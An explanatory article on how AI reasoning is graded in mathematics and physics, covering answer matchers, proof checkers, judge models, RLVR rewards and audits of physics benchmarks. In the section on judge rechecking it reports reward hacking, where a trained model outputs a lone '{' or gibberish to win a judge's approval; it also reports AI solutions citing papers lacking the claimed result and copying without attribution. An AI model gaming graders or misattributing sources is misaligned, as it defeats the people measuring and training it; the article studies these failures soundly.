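# Grading and training AI reasoning beyond mathematics: physics, programming and research without a single right answer

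## What makes mathematical answers easy to grade?

Since 2024, AI companies have trained many large language models, which are programs that generate text, to work through a problem at length before answering. Much of that training has used mathematics. A question such as "how many diagonals does a convex polygon with 12 sides have?" has one answer, 54, and a short program can compare a model's answer with it almost instantly. Physics and computer science have fewer questions like this. A physics answer may depend on a sign or a unit that the question didn't specify. A program can pass every test written for it and still be wrong. A research plan has no single right answer to check it against.

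How far the methods used for mathematics carry over to these fields depends largely on the grader, which is whatever decides whether an answer is right or how good it is. A grader can be a program that follows fixed rules (a checker), a language model that assesses other models' work (a judge model), or a person. Researchers use graders both to measure a model on a fixed set of problems (a benchmark) and to supply the reward that trains it. A grading mistake that would make a benchmark score wrong changes what the model learns when it happens in training.

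### Matching, proving and reading

The simplest way to grade mathematics is to ignore the working and compare the final answer with a reference answer, which the test's makers consider correct. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a typical matching program for MATH, a popular collection of competition problems. The program looks for the last expression that the model put in a box or, if there is none, for the phrase "the final answer is". It strips units, currency signs and formatting from both answers and rewrites fractions and roots in a standard way. It accepts the answer if the two now agree, or if both are numbers that differ by no more than a millionth. Otherwise, it subtracts one expression from the other with algebra software and accepts the answer if the difference simplifies to zero within five seconds. The program deliberately does not use the last number anywhere in the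 text as the answer, because a number in the working would sometimes match the reference answer by luck.

Test makers can write even very hard problems so that a program can grade the answers. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) cites FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished expert-level problems whose final answers are all integers or symbolic expressions. This format lets a program check the answers and also makes the problems usable for training.

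Most mathematics beyond school, though, consists of proofs. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. Someone must first write both the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, notes that Lean's core program certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but cannot certify that the statement expresses the intended problem. For example, a theorem that begins "for every natural number smaller than zero" is true whatever comes next, since there are no such numbers.

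Slips of this sort happen in practice. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), some participants translated a problem wrongly and then gave a correct proof of the wrong statement, so the experts who graded them had to read statement and proof alike. The gap also appears at a much larger scale. OpenAI released 372 results on open mathematical problems in October 2026, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported days later that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate but that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. (Engineers use proof checkers on software too, where the theorem is a specification of what the program should do.)

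The remaining option is to have someone read the proof. A reader can handle any notation and any line of argument, but reading takes time and requires judgment calls. Judge models read faster than people but do not reliably agree with them. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested a rule that passes a proof only when three automated verdicts all pass it. On 1,000 human-graded proofs, the rule disagreed with the human grade on 121, passing 45 that the human had failed and failing 76 that the human had passed. Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguity, such as whether an Olympiad solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

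Judge models are sometimes too lenient and sometimes stricter than human experts. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found them too lenient on university-level proofs. One gave 0.9 out of 1.0 to a proof that lacked a necessary assumption. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), International Mathematical Olympiad medallists re-graded 50 proofs. They gave the same score as the judge model on 30 and a higher score on the other 20.

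### From verdict to training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using a checker's verdicts on its answers. Gupta and Joshi trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and credit the model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of RLVR in four steps.

1. The model attempts the same problem several times. Because it picks each fragment of text partly at random, the attempts differ.
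2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it does not.
3. The training program converts each reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

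The conversion in step 3 is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero across the group. If only 1 of the 8 had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a correct attempt counts for more when fewer attempts succeed.

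If all 8 attempts succeed, or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. (Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR has no success to amplify on a problem the model never solves.

The training signal depends entirely on those ones and zeros. If the checker rejects one of the two correct attempts because of how the model wrote the answer, the other correct attempt gets +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones, so training makes a correct solution less probable. If the checker instead recognises both correct attempts but also accepts a wrong one, all three get +1.29, and training reinforces the error as strongly as the correct solutions.

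### What grading errors do to a score

These two mistakes need names. A false rejection is a correct answer marked wrong, and f is the share of correct answers that suffer it. A false acceptance is a wrong answer marked correct, and a is the share of wrong answers that get through. Let p be the model's true accuracy. Of all its answers, a share p is correct, and the checker accepts 1 − f of those. A share 1 − p is wrong, and the checker accepts a of those. Adding the two gives the score that the benchmark reports:

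observed score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)a

With p = 0.9, f = 0.6 and a = 0.02, the first term is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the second is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The sum is 0.362, so a model that answers 90% of questions correctly appears to score about 36%.

The formula can be rewritten as a + p(1 − f − a), so the observed score is a straight line in p that starts at a and has slope 1 − f − a, which is 0.38 in the example. A flawless model would score 40%, and a weak model with a true accuracy of 30% would score about 13%, so a real gap of 70 points would appear as about 27. False rejections lower every model's score and also shrink the differences between good and bad models, so a reader of the table may conclude that the whole field has stopped improving.

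Anyone who knows f and a can solve for p: p = (observed score − a)/(1 − f − a), here (0.362 − 0.02)/0.38 = 0.9. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores that come from judge models. Estimating the two rates requires a sample of answers with trustworthy grades. The rates also differ from one model to the next, which makes the correction go wrong.

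The slope also matters in training. Rad and colleagues show mathematically that if the checker's errors are random, a model improves when the slope is positive, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. It drifts when the slope is zero and gets worse when it is negative. They found the same turning point in experiments with a small model on Python programming tasks. Real checkers' errors are rarely this random, and a model can learn to trigger some of them.

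### How often checkers of mathematics err

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the error rates of three widely used checkers. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets, collected answers from several models, and had the language model GPT-4o judge which answers agreed with the reference. Two people repeated that judgment on a sample of 1,000 and agreed with GPT-4o almost perfectly. On the mathematics sets, at least 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. False rejections were more common. The table shows the share of correct answers that each checker rejected, using answers from one strong reasoning model. Its last row covers a fifth set, of general science questions.

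| Problem set | Verl (compares text) | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

Huang and colleagues report an average false rejection rate of 14% on mathematics, but that is for the crudest of the three checkers. The two that can interpret mathematical notation average 7% or 8%. The science row is the alarming one, because even an f of 0.6 is within the range that ordinary checkers reached there.

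False rejections were also more common for stronger models, so they lower the best models' scores the most. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and can be written in more forms.

Graders can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference answer. In one case, the reference was the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model's equivalent answer, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, was rejected. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) records a case in which the algebra program SymPy failed to equate two versions of −4in because the letters were in a different order and one version set the i in upright type. The rule for MATH problems in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, though the paper acknowledges that this strictness may mislabel equivalent forms. The instructions for the judge model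 in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) give the same pair as an example of equivalent answers.

Grades depend heavily on checker settings that few readers of a benchmark see. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a checker that wrongly accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

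A different audit in the survey found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This percentage is a share of the rejected responses, not of the correct ones, so it can be much higher than f. If a model is right 90% of the time, an f of 7% is enough to produce it, because the grader rejects 6.3 correct answers along with 10 wrong ones in every hundred.

One fix is to have a judge model recheck whatever the checker rejects. Huang and colleagues tried this in training. With the Hugging Face checker alone, their model reached an average of 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, and with a small general-purpose judge as backup it reached 57.3%. They then trained the judge specifically for this job. The judge became more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the model trained with it peaked at only 55.6%. After about 450 rounds, its rewards rose sharply while its real accuracy collapsed,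 because it had learned to output a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish that the judge would accept. Earning a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task is called reward hacking, and it is a constant risk for tasks that have no exact checker.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

Even a perfect answer matcher cannot detect flawed reasoning that leads to the right answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes correctly gets 1/4, but the method fails on nearly every other fraction. Accepting the answer is right if the grader is meant to check only the final result, but Gupta and Joshi class it as a false acceptance if the aim is valid reasoning. The choice also affects conclusions about training. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that measures requiring both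 valid reasoning and the right answer often show larger gains from RLVR than measures based on the answer alone.

Grading research mathematics means assessing the reasoning itself. The First Proof project, which was set up to test AI systems on such reasoning, shows how much work this takes. In February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues published ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one in about five pages or less and kept the solutions off the internet. They set no formal grading scheme. A question may have several correct proofs or counterexamples, and they thought only a human expert could assess them.

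*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal grading introduced in the second round, in which 30 mathematicians refereed 39 solutions from four AI systems without knowing which system had written which. Two or three referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. When referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the editors suggested calling a revision minor if they would trust a competent colleague to fix the gap without checking the fix. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The referees noticed that the systems tended to write out routine steps in meticulous detail and rush the hardest one, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. No matcher could have caught this pattern.

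By the third round, in October 2026, the systems had improved a good deal. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls several AI models many times, answered 9 of 10 new problems correctly, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 7 on its own. The grading had also changed. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or better counting as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A wrong proof could lose points but a blank page could not, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) interprets as a penalty for the work of reading a bad proof. In the second round, 30 experts needed a two-day meeting for 39 solutions. By comparison, a single batch in the training runs of Huang and colleagues held 8,192 answers, and a run went through hundreds of batches.

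### Four ways in which correctness becomes less objective

**One answer has many forms.** This is the mildest case, because two expressions are either equal or not. Better software can accept many of the correct answers that graders wrongly reject, but never all of them, because Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can decide equality for every pair of expressions built from ordinary functions.

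**Some questions leave a convention open.** One problem in Huang and colleagues' study asks for an angle without naming a unit. The reference answer is π/4, the model wrote 45°, and the checker rejected it. Converting the units shows that these answers are equal, but sometimes two correct answers are not. Asked for the smallest natural number, some mathematicians will say 0 and others 1. A better checker doesn't help there, because the fault lies in the question or its answer key. Physics has many more such choices of convention.

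**The check covers only part of the task.** A matcher checks only the last line of a solution. Lean checks the proof, but not whether the formal statement matches what the theorem's author intended. Software tests run a program on only a few of its possible inputs. These checks can therefore accept flawed work, and training increases that risk because the model isn't rewarded for the part of the task that goes unchecked. More checks narrow the gap but take more work, and it is usually hard to tell how much of the gap remains.

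**Quality has several dimensions, and people weigh them differently.** One solution in First Proof's second round followed a published paper line by line in places, down to the labels in the argument, without citing it. The editors passed it with minor revisions because they had ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof could be rated no lower, but added that a journal would probably have rejected it immediately. In the third round, the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and found adequate citations in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions. A ranking or training reward requires combining such scores, and two competent referees may weight them differently without either being wrong. The formula for the observed score doesn't help with choosing weights, because f and a are defined only where some answers are in fact correct and the rest are wrong.

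## How is a physics answer checked against an answer key?

The answer to a mathematics problem is usually just a number or expression, and the grader only has to decide whether it equals the reference. A physics answer describes something measurable, so it also has a unit, a precision, and conventions for signs, scales and symbols. Two physicists can choose different conventions and both be right. The two answers in each pair in the table mean the same thing to a physicist. The pairs come from *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that grades solutions step by step, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an expert audit of six physics benchmarks.

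| What differs | One answer | An equivalent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 50 Hz | 50 s⁻¹ |
| Physical constant | F = kQq/r² | F = Qq/(4πε₀r²) |
| Rounding | x = (5/2) ln 10 m | x ≈ 5.76 m |
| Name of a quantity | m dV/dt = −bV² | m d²x/dt² = −b(dx/dt)² |
| Sign convention | F = −3E(0)x/(n²ℓ²) | F = 3E(0)x/(nℓ)² |
| Range of a variable | T = 2π√(a³/GM) | T = 2πa√(a/GM) |

The two sign conventions describe the force between the ends of a polymer, a long chain-like molecule. The minus sign shows that the force is attractive, and the version without it gives only the size. The answer with the minus sign also included an exponential factor, which tends to 1 when the ends are close together. The question was about that case, so the grader had to recognise an approximation as well as a sign convention, and it marked the answer wrong. The formulas for T are Kepler's third law, and they agree only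 if a, which measures the size of an orbit, is positive. A physicist would take this for granted, but algebra software needs it as an explicit assumption.

A test maker can put this missing information into the question, into the grader, or into both.

### Fixing the form of the answer in advance

CritPt, a benchmark of 71 small research projects by more than 50 physicists, relies mostly on the wording of its questions to make answers checkable. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) explains that every problem states its symbols, conventions and units. The model first solves the problem in ordinary prose and mathematics, then copies its final answer into a code template, under instructions to do no further reasoning. Separating these steps keeps the formatting from interfering with the physics.

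Zhu and colleagues published only one challenge in full, and it concerns errors in a small quantum computer. Its template defines a single symbol, p, for the error rate of a quantum gate, and leaves one line blank for a formula in p. The model therefore cannot choose its own variable names or what to return. A program then compares the answer with the reference in one of three ways.

- **Numbers** must fall within a tolerance that the problem's author chose. Exact results must by default agree to 12 significant digits.
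- **Expressions** go to the algebra program SymPy, which tests whether they are equal and tries to simplify them. Where that isn't enough, the graders add routines written for the particular problem. For an easier part of the quantum-computer challenge the reference is (1 − 12p/15)². A model that wrote 1 − 8p/5 + 16p²/25 should pass, because the difference simplifies to zero.
- **Functions** are for formulas too complicated for SymPy, or with too many equivalent forms. The model returns a short Python program, and the grader runs it on inputs that physicists picked, including extreme cases.

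If an answer has several parts, all of them must match. Problems with answers such as 0, 1/2 or π were also avoided, because these turn up so often in physics that a model could guess them.

Each method can still misgrade an answer. A correct expression may be rejected because SymPy fails to simplify its difference from the reference to zero, and a function may pass because it matches the reference on every chosen input, even though it differs elsewhere. An error in copying a long formula into the template loses as much credit as an error in the physics. Outsiders have trouble finding these mistakes because the public grading server, to keep the answers secret, reports only a total for 70 challenges and not which answers it rejected.

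The larger weakness is that the method relies on the author to notice every convention. One CritPt challenge concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which magnetic particles on a lattice of hexagons interact with their neighbours. The model has to say how many lowest-energy states there are, how many of them belong to a certain class, and what their energy is to three decimal places. The problem sets the strength of the interaction, J, to 1 but never writes out the formula for the energy. As Ansari and colleagues' reviewer noticed, J could multiply either of two standard quantities, and physicists commonly use both. One is a product of two Pauli matrices, each of which takes the values +1 and −1. The other is a product of two spin operators, which are half as large:

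S = σ/2, so S × S = (σ × σ)/4

Every term in the energy is such a product, so switching from Pauli matrices to spin operators divides every energy by four. In an illustrative case, one physicist could correctly find −8.000 and another, using spin operators, −2.000. No sensible tolerance would accept both. The number of lowest-energy states stays the same, so a model that picked the other convention would get two of the three parts right but receive no credit under the all-parts rule. The reviewer fixed the question by adding the energy formula, with Pauli matrices and a minus sign in front of each sum.

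### Giving partial credit for a similar formula

An all-or-nothing grade treats a wrong coefficient the same as a wrong theory. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has 500 problems, from high-school level to the Physics Olympiad, and each answer is a single expression such as 2mg + 4mv₀²/l. A program grades each answer with the Expression Edit Distance score, which is meant to distinguish the two kinds of error.

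1. It takes the expression that the model put in a box, removes the formatting, and translates it into SymPy's notation.
2. It assumes that every symbol stands for a positive number, simplifies both the answer and the reference, and tests whether they are equal. If they are, the answer scores 100.
3. If not, it turns each expression into a tree. Numbers and variables are the leaves, and operations such as multiplication or taking a sine are the branching points.
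4. It finds the smallest number of points, or nodes, that it must insert, delete or replace to turn the reference tree into the model's tree.

Dividing that number by the size of the reference tree gives the relative distance r, which sets the score:

r = edits needed / nodes in the reference tree

score = 100 if r = 0; 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6; otherwise 0

Suppose the reference tree has 20 nodes. An answer with one wrong coefficient needs one replacement, so r = 0.05 and the score is 55. Six such changes lower the score to 30, and twelve lower it to zero. The scoring reduces the penalty for a large missing term, because a term often stands for one physical effect, such as the contribution of an electric dipole to a voltage. Inserting or deleting a branch of x nodes counts as x edits if x is 5 or less, and as 5 + 0.6(x − 5) edits if x is more than 5. Leaving out a ten-node term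 counts as 8 edits instead of 10, so the answer scores 20 instead of 10.

Qiu and colleagues estimate that, with partial credit, their 500 problems separate models about as well as 1,500 problems graded right or wrong. This estimate concerns statistical noise and doesn't show that a higher partial score reflects better physics. The program treats all nodes alike, so writing a time where a length belongs can count as one edit, the same as a wrong coefficient, even if the result no longer has the right units. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a check of units. They also note that the score ignores the reasoning behind the answer.

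The method can also fail before it reaches the tree. One PHYBench problem has three identical balls on a smooth table, touching each other, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball sits on top. Each ball has weight P, and the model must find the tension in the rope. The reference answer is (√6/18)P. Ansari and colleagues report that the model GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6) and scored zero. Multiplying the top and bottom of its answer by √6 gives exactly the reference:

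P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = (√6/18)P

The program probably failed to read the answer, since it returns zero after any error in formatting or conversion. The algebra is a less likely cause because SymPy rewrites 1/√6 as √6/6 automatically. A zero looks suspicious when the answer is this simple. But if the program had failed to recognise the equality and found the two trees similar, the model might have received 40 points, which would have looked like a legitimate partial grade. Ansari and colleagues counted only scores of 100 as correct for this reason.

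The original score covers only single expressions. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark in condensed matter physics, extends it to equations, intervals, matrices and inequalities.

### Grading the steps

Physics teachers usually give marks for the working, and PRISM-Physics does too, without a human or a judge model reading the solution. Zhao and colleagues took most of their problems from a book of qualifying questions for American PhD students. Language models rewrote each problem so that it defined every variable and stated the required form of the answer. They then reduced the worked solution to a graph of its key formulas, with an arrow from each formula to those derived from it.

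To grade a solution, a program extracts all its formulas and compares them with those in the graph. It gives credit for each formula in the graph that the solution contains, and for every formula on which that one depends:

score = (matched formulas + formulas they depend on) / all formulas in the graph

One of the problems shows how this works. A diver falls from a height h into water, where the drag is b times the square of the speed and buoyancy cancels weight. A simplified graph, made up here for illustration, could contain five formulas:

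- A: V₀ = √(2gh), the speed on hitting the water
- B: m dV/dt = −bV², the equation of motion under water
- C: V(x) = V₀e^(−bx/m), the speed at depth x, which depends on B
- D: x = (m/b) ln 10, the depth at which the speed has fallen to a tenth, which depends on C
- E: x(t) = (m/b) ln(1 + bV₀t/m), the depth at time t, which depends on C

If a solution contains only E, the program also credits C and B because E depends on them, and the score is 3/5. Counting only the formulas that appear would give 1/5, which is harsh on a model that didn't write out every step. Crediting everything listed before E would give 5/5, even though E does not depend on A or D.

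The rule can give credit to a solution without correct reasoning. A model that has memorized E from a textbook gets the same 3/5 for stating it, and loses no points for false formulas elsewhere in its solution. The rule can also deny credit for correct steps in a different method. From B, a student can work out the speed as a function of time, V₀/(1 + bV₀t/m), and integrate it to get E without using C. If the student makes a mistake in the integration, only B earns credit, because the correct formula for the speed doesn't match anything in the graph.

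*PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of Olympiad-level problems, grades the model's own derivation because physics problems often have several valid solutions. Each step earns 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if the idea is right but the execution contains a slip or omits a condition, and 0 if it is wrong or irrelevant. The final answer gets a separate, strict grade. Grading the derivation requires a grader who can follow an unfamiliar argument, which a program that matches formulas cannot do.

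Most steps are equations, which are harder to match than answers. F = ma and a = F/m are the same law, but subtracting the right side from the left gives F − ma for one and a − F/m for the other, which are different expressions. Zhao and colleagues' program therefore tests whether two equations have the same solutions. It first puts constants and units into a standard form, for example by replacing k with 1/(4πε₀). It then picks one variable at random, gives the others random values between 2 and 20, and solves both equations for the chosen variable. With F = 12 and m = 4, both versions give a = 3. The program accepts the pair if it completes ten such trials within 40 attempts and the solutions agree every time to about one part in a million.

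A single trial could miss a real difference. Zhao and colleagues give the example of x = A₀ + A₁t²δ and x = A₀ + 2A₁t²δ, where δ is about a hundred-millionth. Solving for x gives nearly identical values because the δ term is so small, but solving for A₁ gives values that differ by a factor of two. If about half of trials miss the difference, ten trials will all miss it about one time in a thousand.

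Using only positive values lets the program accept both versions of Kepler's law. However, it also means the program cannot distinguish a quantity from its absolute value, which matters for quantities that can be negative, such as electric charge. The program also rejects any pair of equations for which it can't complete ten trials, so two identical equations count as different if they are too hard for it to solve.

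Ansari and colleagues found a false rejection on the diving problem. A model's answers agreed with the reference in all four parts, but the benchmark's grade for final answers was zero. Two differences might explain this. The model gave a depth of 5.76 m, while the reference gives (5/2) ln 10 m, or about 5.7565 m. A physicist would ignore that gap, but it is hundreds of times larger than one part in a million. The model also wrote the equation of motion with V where the reference has dx/dt, and a program can match the two only if it is given V = dx/dt.

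Zhao and colleagues compared their step scores with those of human experts on 70 solutions by one model. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two graders rank the solutions identically and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The graph method reached 0.35, a judge model 0.29, and an earlier step-by-step method 0.21. All three are low, and with only 70 solutions the graph method's lead over the judge model could easily be chance. The judge also gave only pass or fail, so it could not rank partly correct solutions.

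### Turning every answer into a number

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) changed the questions in *TheoPhysEval* so that every answer is a number or a short list of numbers, which avoids comparing formulas. Many of its 50 unpublished research problems would naturally have a formula as the answer. The team considered having a judge model translate each formula into standard notation before passing it to algebra software, but decided that this would add errors.

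One question originally asked for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into photons by scattering off electrons in a solid. Two correct formulas for this rate could look very different. The revised question specifies how the solid responds to electric fields and gives the strength of the coupling between axions and photons, a characteristic frequency of 16.6 eV, a refractive index of 1.5, and an axion speed of a thousandth of the speed of light. It then asks for the numerical rate at axion masses of 25 eV and 15 eV, in a fixed order and unit. Chandra and colleagues supply values for irrelevant quantities as well as relevant ones, because a list of only the relevant ones would show the model which variables belong in the formula.

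The rope problem shows why this works. Let each ball weigh 18 newtons. The two answers then become:

- reference: (√6/18) × 18 = √6 = 2.449 newtons
- model: 18/(3√6) = 18/7.348 = 2.449 newtons

A grader that compares numbers doesn't need rules for handling square roots. Here one value of P is enough, because both answers are proportional to P. In general, a careless choice of values can hide an error, because different formulas can agree at a single point. For example, x² equals x when x = 1 and equals 2x when x = 2. Testing less convenient values, or two cases as in the axion question, makes such coincidences unlikely.

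Converting answers to numbers does not help with the honeycomb problem. Its disputed answer was already a number, and evaluating it more precisely would not show whether J multiplies Pauli matrices or spin operators. Chandra and colleagues met the same difficulty. After their final runs, an automated analysis found two problems whose conventions were not fully specified, so they widened the answer key to accept the conventions the models had used. That is fair to those models, but a later model that uses another legitimate convention could still be marked wrong.

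The method also does not check the derivation. In one problem about random walks, the model must prove its result analytically and then report three numerical coefficients. Only the numbers count towards the grade, so a model could estimate them by simulation and prove nothing. Even when a model does derive a formula, the grader checks only its value at one or two points. An expert can often see from a wrong formula that someone dropped a factor of two or left out one effect, and give partial credit, but a wrong number rarely shows this.

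Chandra and colleagues describe one problem that is hard to convert into a question with a numerical answer. The model sees a curve and must find a differential equation that produces it, with at most five terms and round coefficients between −1000 and 1000. The answer is an equation with no obvious quantity to calculate from it, and more than one equation might fit the curve. A grader could solve the proposed equation and compare the resulting curve with the original, much as CritPt runs a submitted function on test inputs, but someone would have to decide how close the two curves must be.

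## Do low physics scores show weak models or faulty tests?

By the summer of 2026, AI models were solving open problems in mathematics while scoring poorly on physics questions with known answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol got 32.3% on CritPt and 47.3% on HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 expert-written questions from many fields. Ansari and colleagues, a team led from Yale University, thought these scores were hard to reconcile with what physicists said about using the models in their work. In September 2026 they published the audit that found the rope, diving and honeycomb cases.

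The audit covered six benchmarks. The questions in UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics come from existing exercises and exams or resemble them, so models' training data may include some of the answers. Experts wrote new questions for HLE-Physics, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 problems in condensed matter theory.

### Sorting the apparent mistakes

The auditors gave each case one of three labels. A benchmark error means that the question was ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, or that the reference answer was wrong. A grader error means that the grader rejected a correct answer although the question and reference answer were sound. A model error means that the model answered a sound question incorrectly. If a model made a real mistake on a faulty question, the auditors labeled the case a benchmark error and did not count it against the model.

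To save the experts' time, the team mostly showed them questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the model had up to five attempts at each question, and the experts saw the question only if the grader rejected every attempt. On PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, it had one attempt. The model failed 250 of the 502 questions in these runs. For the other two benchmarks, the experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly. They reviewed all of CMT-Benchmark but only 56 of CritPt's 70 challenges, because the team lacked specialists for the other 14.

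| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| Total | 356 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Across all six benchmarks, 19 of 308 errors (6%) were the model's. Ansari and colleagues also report 12 of 250 (5%) for the first four rows alone. That figure is easier to interpret because the 308 errors are not all cases in which the model seemed to fail. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, a faulty question counts as a benchmark error even if the model gave the expected answer.

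Some of the faults are easy to confirm. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle that an observer sees between two stars. The reference answer was −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The question's author had the right formula but made a mistake in the final arithmetic. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct value, 2 − √2.

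A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers three times to choose from, but it gives no distance or speed. A UGPhysics question concerns a particle on a spring, slowed by friction. It asks whether the particle can ever return to its resting point sooner if the friction is weaker than the "critical" amount, which is just enough to prevent overshooting. The reference answer is no, but with weaker friction the particle can arrive earlier and shoot past, so the answer is yes unless the question rules out overshooting.

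### Where the higher scores come from

The team excluded faulty questions from the first four benchmarks and repaired those in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark where it could. It then used a judge model to grade new answers to all six, following HLE's grading instructions. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after these corrections, averaged over four attempts (mean@4), except that the earlier CritPt scores are five-attempt averages from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

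| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
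| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

These increases look alike, but they have different causes, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The new grader accounts for most of the increase in scores on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 26.5% on PHYBench, an average of 26.5 correct answers out of 100. Removing the 13 faulty questions would have raised its score only to 26.5/87, or 30%, even if the model had failed all of them. The remaining 60 points come from regrading, and anyone can check the algebra behind the examples. The old grader also distorted the ranking by putting Gemini 20 points ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol, probably because of how the two models write their formulas. With the new grader they are level.

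On HLE-Physics, by contrast, the removal of questions could account for the entire increase. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95.5 correct answers. That many correct answers would be 82% of the 116 remaining questions, more than the 78.7% the model actually got on them. The improvement therefore depends on whether the 86 excluded questions really were faulty. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often solved such a question correctly and lost the mark because the reference answer was wrong. But they didn't repair these questions and retest the model on them. If they had, its score on all 202 could have been anywhere from 45%, if it failed all 86, to 88%, if it solved them all.

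CMT-Benchmark allows a cleaner comparison because the judge model stayed the same and the experts dropped only one question. They repaired 29 others by changing the question, the reference answer or both, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose by 26 points. However, a repair can make a question easier. One question asks which of four statements about a model of magnetism are true. The reviewer added that the magnets form a one-dimensional chain, and reworded two of the statements so that both became clearly true. The original reference answer was (a) and (c), and GPT-5.6-Sol had chosen (a) and (b). After the repair, the correct answer was (a), (b) and (c), and GPT-5.6-Sol got it right. Ansari and colleagues say that their repairs did not simplify the intended physics, but a model no longer has to identify an assumption once the question states it.

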